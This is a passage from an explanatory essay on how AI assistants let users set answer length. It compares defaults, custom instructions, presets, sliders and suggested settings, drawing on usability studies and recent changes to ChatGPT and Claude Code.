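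Page and colleagues found the opposite when they collected configuration files from 101 users of WordPerfect, a rival word processor. Over 90% had customised something, with an average of nine changes each. The difference is partly because the WordPerfect study counted macros (recorded sequences of actions), even those that came with the program, and changes to a toolbar shown by default. While 77% of participants had changed the toolbar, only 4% had changed the menus. People seem much more willing to customise something they can see and change easily.

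The two studies also differ on who customises. According to Spool, programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of the Word settings, which makes it more surprising that most Claude Code users left the effort level alone. Among WordPerfect users, the only significant factor was how much they used the program, as expected from the break-even sum. Job title, education, age and computer experience made no significant difference.

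Defaults can strongly affect decisions outside software too. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites research in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them by default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. A review of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, summarised by Columbia Business School, found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, about enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from half to three quarters. More recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

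An earlier experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* also shows why an unchanged default is poor evidence of what people want. Only 42% of participants chose to donate their organs when the default was not to donate, but 79% did when they had to choose with nothing selected in advance. A provider could learn more about length preferences by asking users to choose between a short and a full answer than by counting how many leave a setting alone. But the participants made a one-off decision, while people who dislike the length of an assistant's answers are reminded of it with every reply.

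### How many people use custom instructions

No published figure seems to exist for the share of ChatGPT users who have saved custom instructions, or for how many of those instructions mention length. Caswell (2026) includes custom instructions in *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on*, but the title's claim about how few people use them is plausible rather than measured.

The closest figure for the share of ChatGPT users with custom instructions comes from recruitment for the survey by Skjuve and colleagues. They asked 1,071 people with experience of conversational AI whether they had personalised an AI companion in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions or by creating their own version of ChatGPT. Only 213 (20%) said yes, and at least 16 of them had misunderstood what customisation meant. The true share could be higher, because the word "companion" may have led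 people who use ChatGPT only for work to answer no. It could also be lower, because the question covered several features besides custom instructions.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, came close to measuring how many people use custom instructions. They had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users put test questions to the chatbots through their own accounts, and asked them to copy in any custom instructions they had. The paper doesn't report how many had some, and a count would have been too high because the survey first invited people to fill in the instructions if they wanted to. *Offscript* (2025), which tests whether models follow custom instructions, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people use the feature than to how well different prompts work.

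### Whether a control excuses a poor default

Critics of settings argue that they let a provider keep a poor default and treat the result as the user's responsibility. *Choosing our Preferences* (2002), an essay on free software, makes this argument about the text editor Emacs, where copying and pasting to and from other programs didn't work properly unless the user turned on an option. The essay calls this option the "unbreak my application please" button. It also observes that users tend to ask for an option to turn off a fault instead of reporting it. By the same reasoning, if default answers are too long for most people, advising them to save the instruction "be brief" leaves the fault in place for everyone who doesn't.

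Critics also object that the work falls unevenly on users. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) describes the feedback users give to personalise a model as volunteer labour that can benefit the company. It warns that the burden may fall most heavily on minoritised communities, who have to adapt a system that wasn't built around their needs. With length, someone who finds reading difficult may most need short answers and also have the most trouble writing the instruction to get them.

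Defenders of length settings reply that an optional control takes nothing from people who ignore it. They can add that some preferences cannot be guessed from the prompt, since the developer and the student type the same git question. Even the essay's author grants that some preferences are crucial, and asks only whether a product's developer could remove the annoyance for everyone before adding an option.

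An optional control slightly burdens even users who ignore it, because each one makes a product harder to test. ChatGPT's four Characteristics, with three levels each, allow 81 combinations. The eight styles available in November 2025 bring the total to 648, and a three-level length control would raise it to 1,944. But this burden is small compared with the benefit to people who need the control.

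The two sides really part over whether offering a control makes the provider work less on the default. Suppose it does, and default answers are now the wrong length 35% of the time instead of 30%. Using the earlier times and ignoring setup, people with a setting still save 3 seconds per request compared with the old default. Everyone else loses 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 seconds. If people with a setting send a share *a* of all requests, the average gain per request is

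3*a* − 0.75(1 − *a*) seconds

Users as a whole save time only if *a*, the share who use the control, is more than 20%. Below that, they lose time overall, and the loss falls entirely on people who never used the control. If the provider works just as hard on the default as before, nobody loses time and the defenders are right at any level of adoption.

No AI company has published evidence that would settle this, such as how often users corrected the length of default answers before and after the company added a control. Examples from other software partly support the critics. Xu and colleagues quote developers of the data-storage system HDFS discussing a value they were unsure about: "how about making it configurable?" The researchers found nobody who had ever set it. Emacs still had its option to make copying work when the 2002 essay complained about it, and the developers didn't fix the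 default until 2012. These cases show that developers can add a control instead of deciding what the default should be, but they don't show how often this happens.

Recent product changes support the defenders. Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher effort default even though every user could already choose it. In August 2026, three years after custom instructions arrived, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to give more focused answers and fit the level of detail to the question. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether they can cycle to the beach without getting soaked. The older model answers in about 175 words and the new one in about 70. The shorter answer leaves out a warning about high surf and rip currents, which the rider hadn't asked about but might have wanted.

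So offering controls didn't stop either company from working on its defaults, though they might have acted sooner without the controls. Companies also have other reasons to improve a default, since most complaints probably come from people who use it.

Settings can help a provider improve its defaults by showing what people change. Page and colleagues found that 44% of WordPerfect users had removed buttons from the standard toolbar, and suggested that the designers could have chosen better buttons. If a large share of custom instructions asked for shorter answers, OpenAI would have similar evidence that its default answers were too long. But heavy users are probably more likely to save instructions, and a default that suits them may be too terse for beginners.

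### Free text, presets, sliders and suggestions

Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a guide for engineers, treats configuration as an interface that asks users questions. Ways of setting response length differ in how hard those questions are to answer and in who has to start the process.

| Design | Who notices the problem | What the user does to set it | What the user does to revise it |
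|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | User | Finds the page and writes an instruction | Rewrites the instruction |
| Preset | User | Finds the menu and picks a style | Picks another style |
| Length control | User | Moves a slider | Moves it again |
| Suggestion | Assistant | Accepts or declines | Waits for another offer, or edits the saved preference |

Free-text instructions take the most work to write, but they can express exceptions, such as short answers about git and full ones about tax. The assistant can help write them, though the user still has to check whether the result works. In the survey by Skjuve and colleagues, 41% of participants had involved the AI in customising itself, and some had asked it to review a draft of their instructions or suggest improvements.

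Users don't have to write anything to use a preset, which suits the many people who, according to Simo, prefer simple, guided control. However, they have to accept the whole style, so someone who picks ChatGPT's Efficient preset for its short answers also gets its bluntness.

A single length control avoids that problem, though ChatGPT doesn't have one. The best evidence for such a control comes from a study of a slider that sets the complexity of each answer. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, had 16 people, mostly researchers, read about unfamiliar scientific topics with and without the five-level slider. Thirteen valued the flexibility. Seven, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider, had typed the level they wanted into follow-up messages, so the slider replaced work they were already doing. Twelve wanted simpler answers to be shorter as well.

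Ten participants thought the levels needed to be more distinct. Indistinct levels may be less of a problem for length than for complexity. When Panigrahi and August had models write five versions of an answer, DeepSeek‑V3.1 made each version longer than the last for 99% of the questions. No model increased jargon at every step for more than 46% of the questions.

A slider is less precise than a written instruction, but it can still save users more time because it is quicker to set. Suppose each wrong-length answer takes 15 seconds to fix. A slider takes 15 seconds to set and lowers the share of wrong-length answers from 30% to 20%, while free text takes 300 seconds and lowers it to 10%. The slider makes up its setup time after 10 requests and free text after 100. Free text saves more time overall than the slider only after 190 requests, so a product with both would serve light and heavy users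 better than one with free text alone.

Users can also state a preference by choosing between examples. Bo and colleagues tested a design in which people repeatedly pick the answer they prefer until the system settles on a level. They compared it with a slider and with a system that learns silently from the user's reactions. The 14 participants used the designs to plan activities such as meals out, and they differed in how much control they wanted. The study did not test answer length, but choosing between examples could let a user pick a one-line or a three-paragraph answer to the git question without describing the difference.

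When an assistant suggests a setting, the user only has to say yes or no. Page and colleagues mention a successful system from the 1990s that analysed how people used a spreadsheet and suggested ways to customise it. An assistant that offers to save a preference, as ChatGPT did in a November 2025 test, would help people who don't know that the setting exists. It would help the student less, because the student is unlikely to ask for a missing warning, and without that request the assistant has no reason to make an offer.

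If an assistant infers length preferences without asking, users don't have to answer a question, but they do have to check what it has stored. In the histories that Zaman and Hoque studied, ChatGPT saved more than 95% of its memories without the user asking it to. It sometimes recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnoses. An assistant could similarly store a one-time request for a short answer as a permanent preference.

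The position of a control also affects how much work it takes to use. Participants in *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), who tried a panel of sliders and switches for tone, style and length, said it reduced repeated prompting. One wanted a length control near the message box so they wouldn't have to search for it. Three wanted separate settings for each chat or type of conversation. This would let the developer get short answers about git and long ones about tax without writing rules, but they would have to choose a length each time they started a new kind of conversation.
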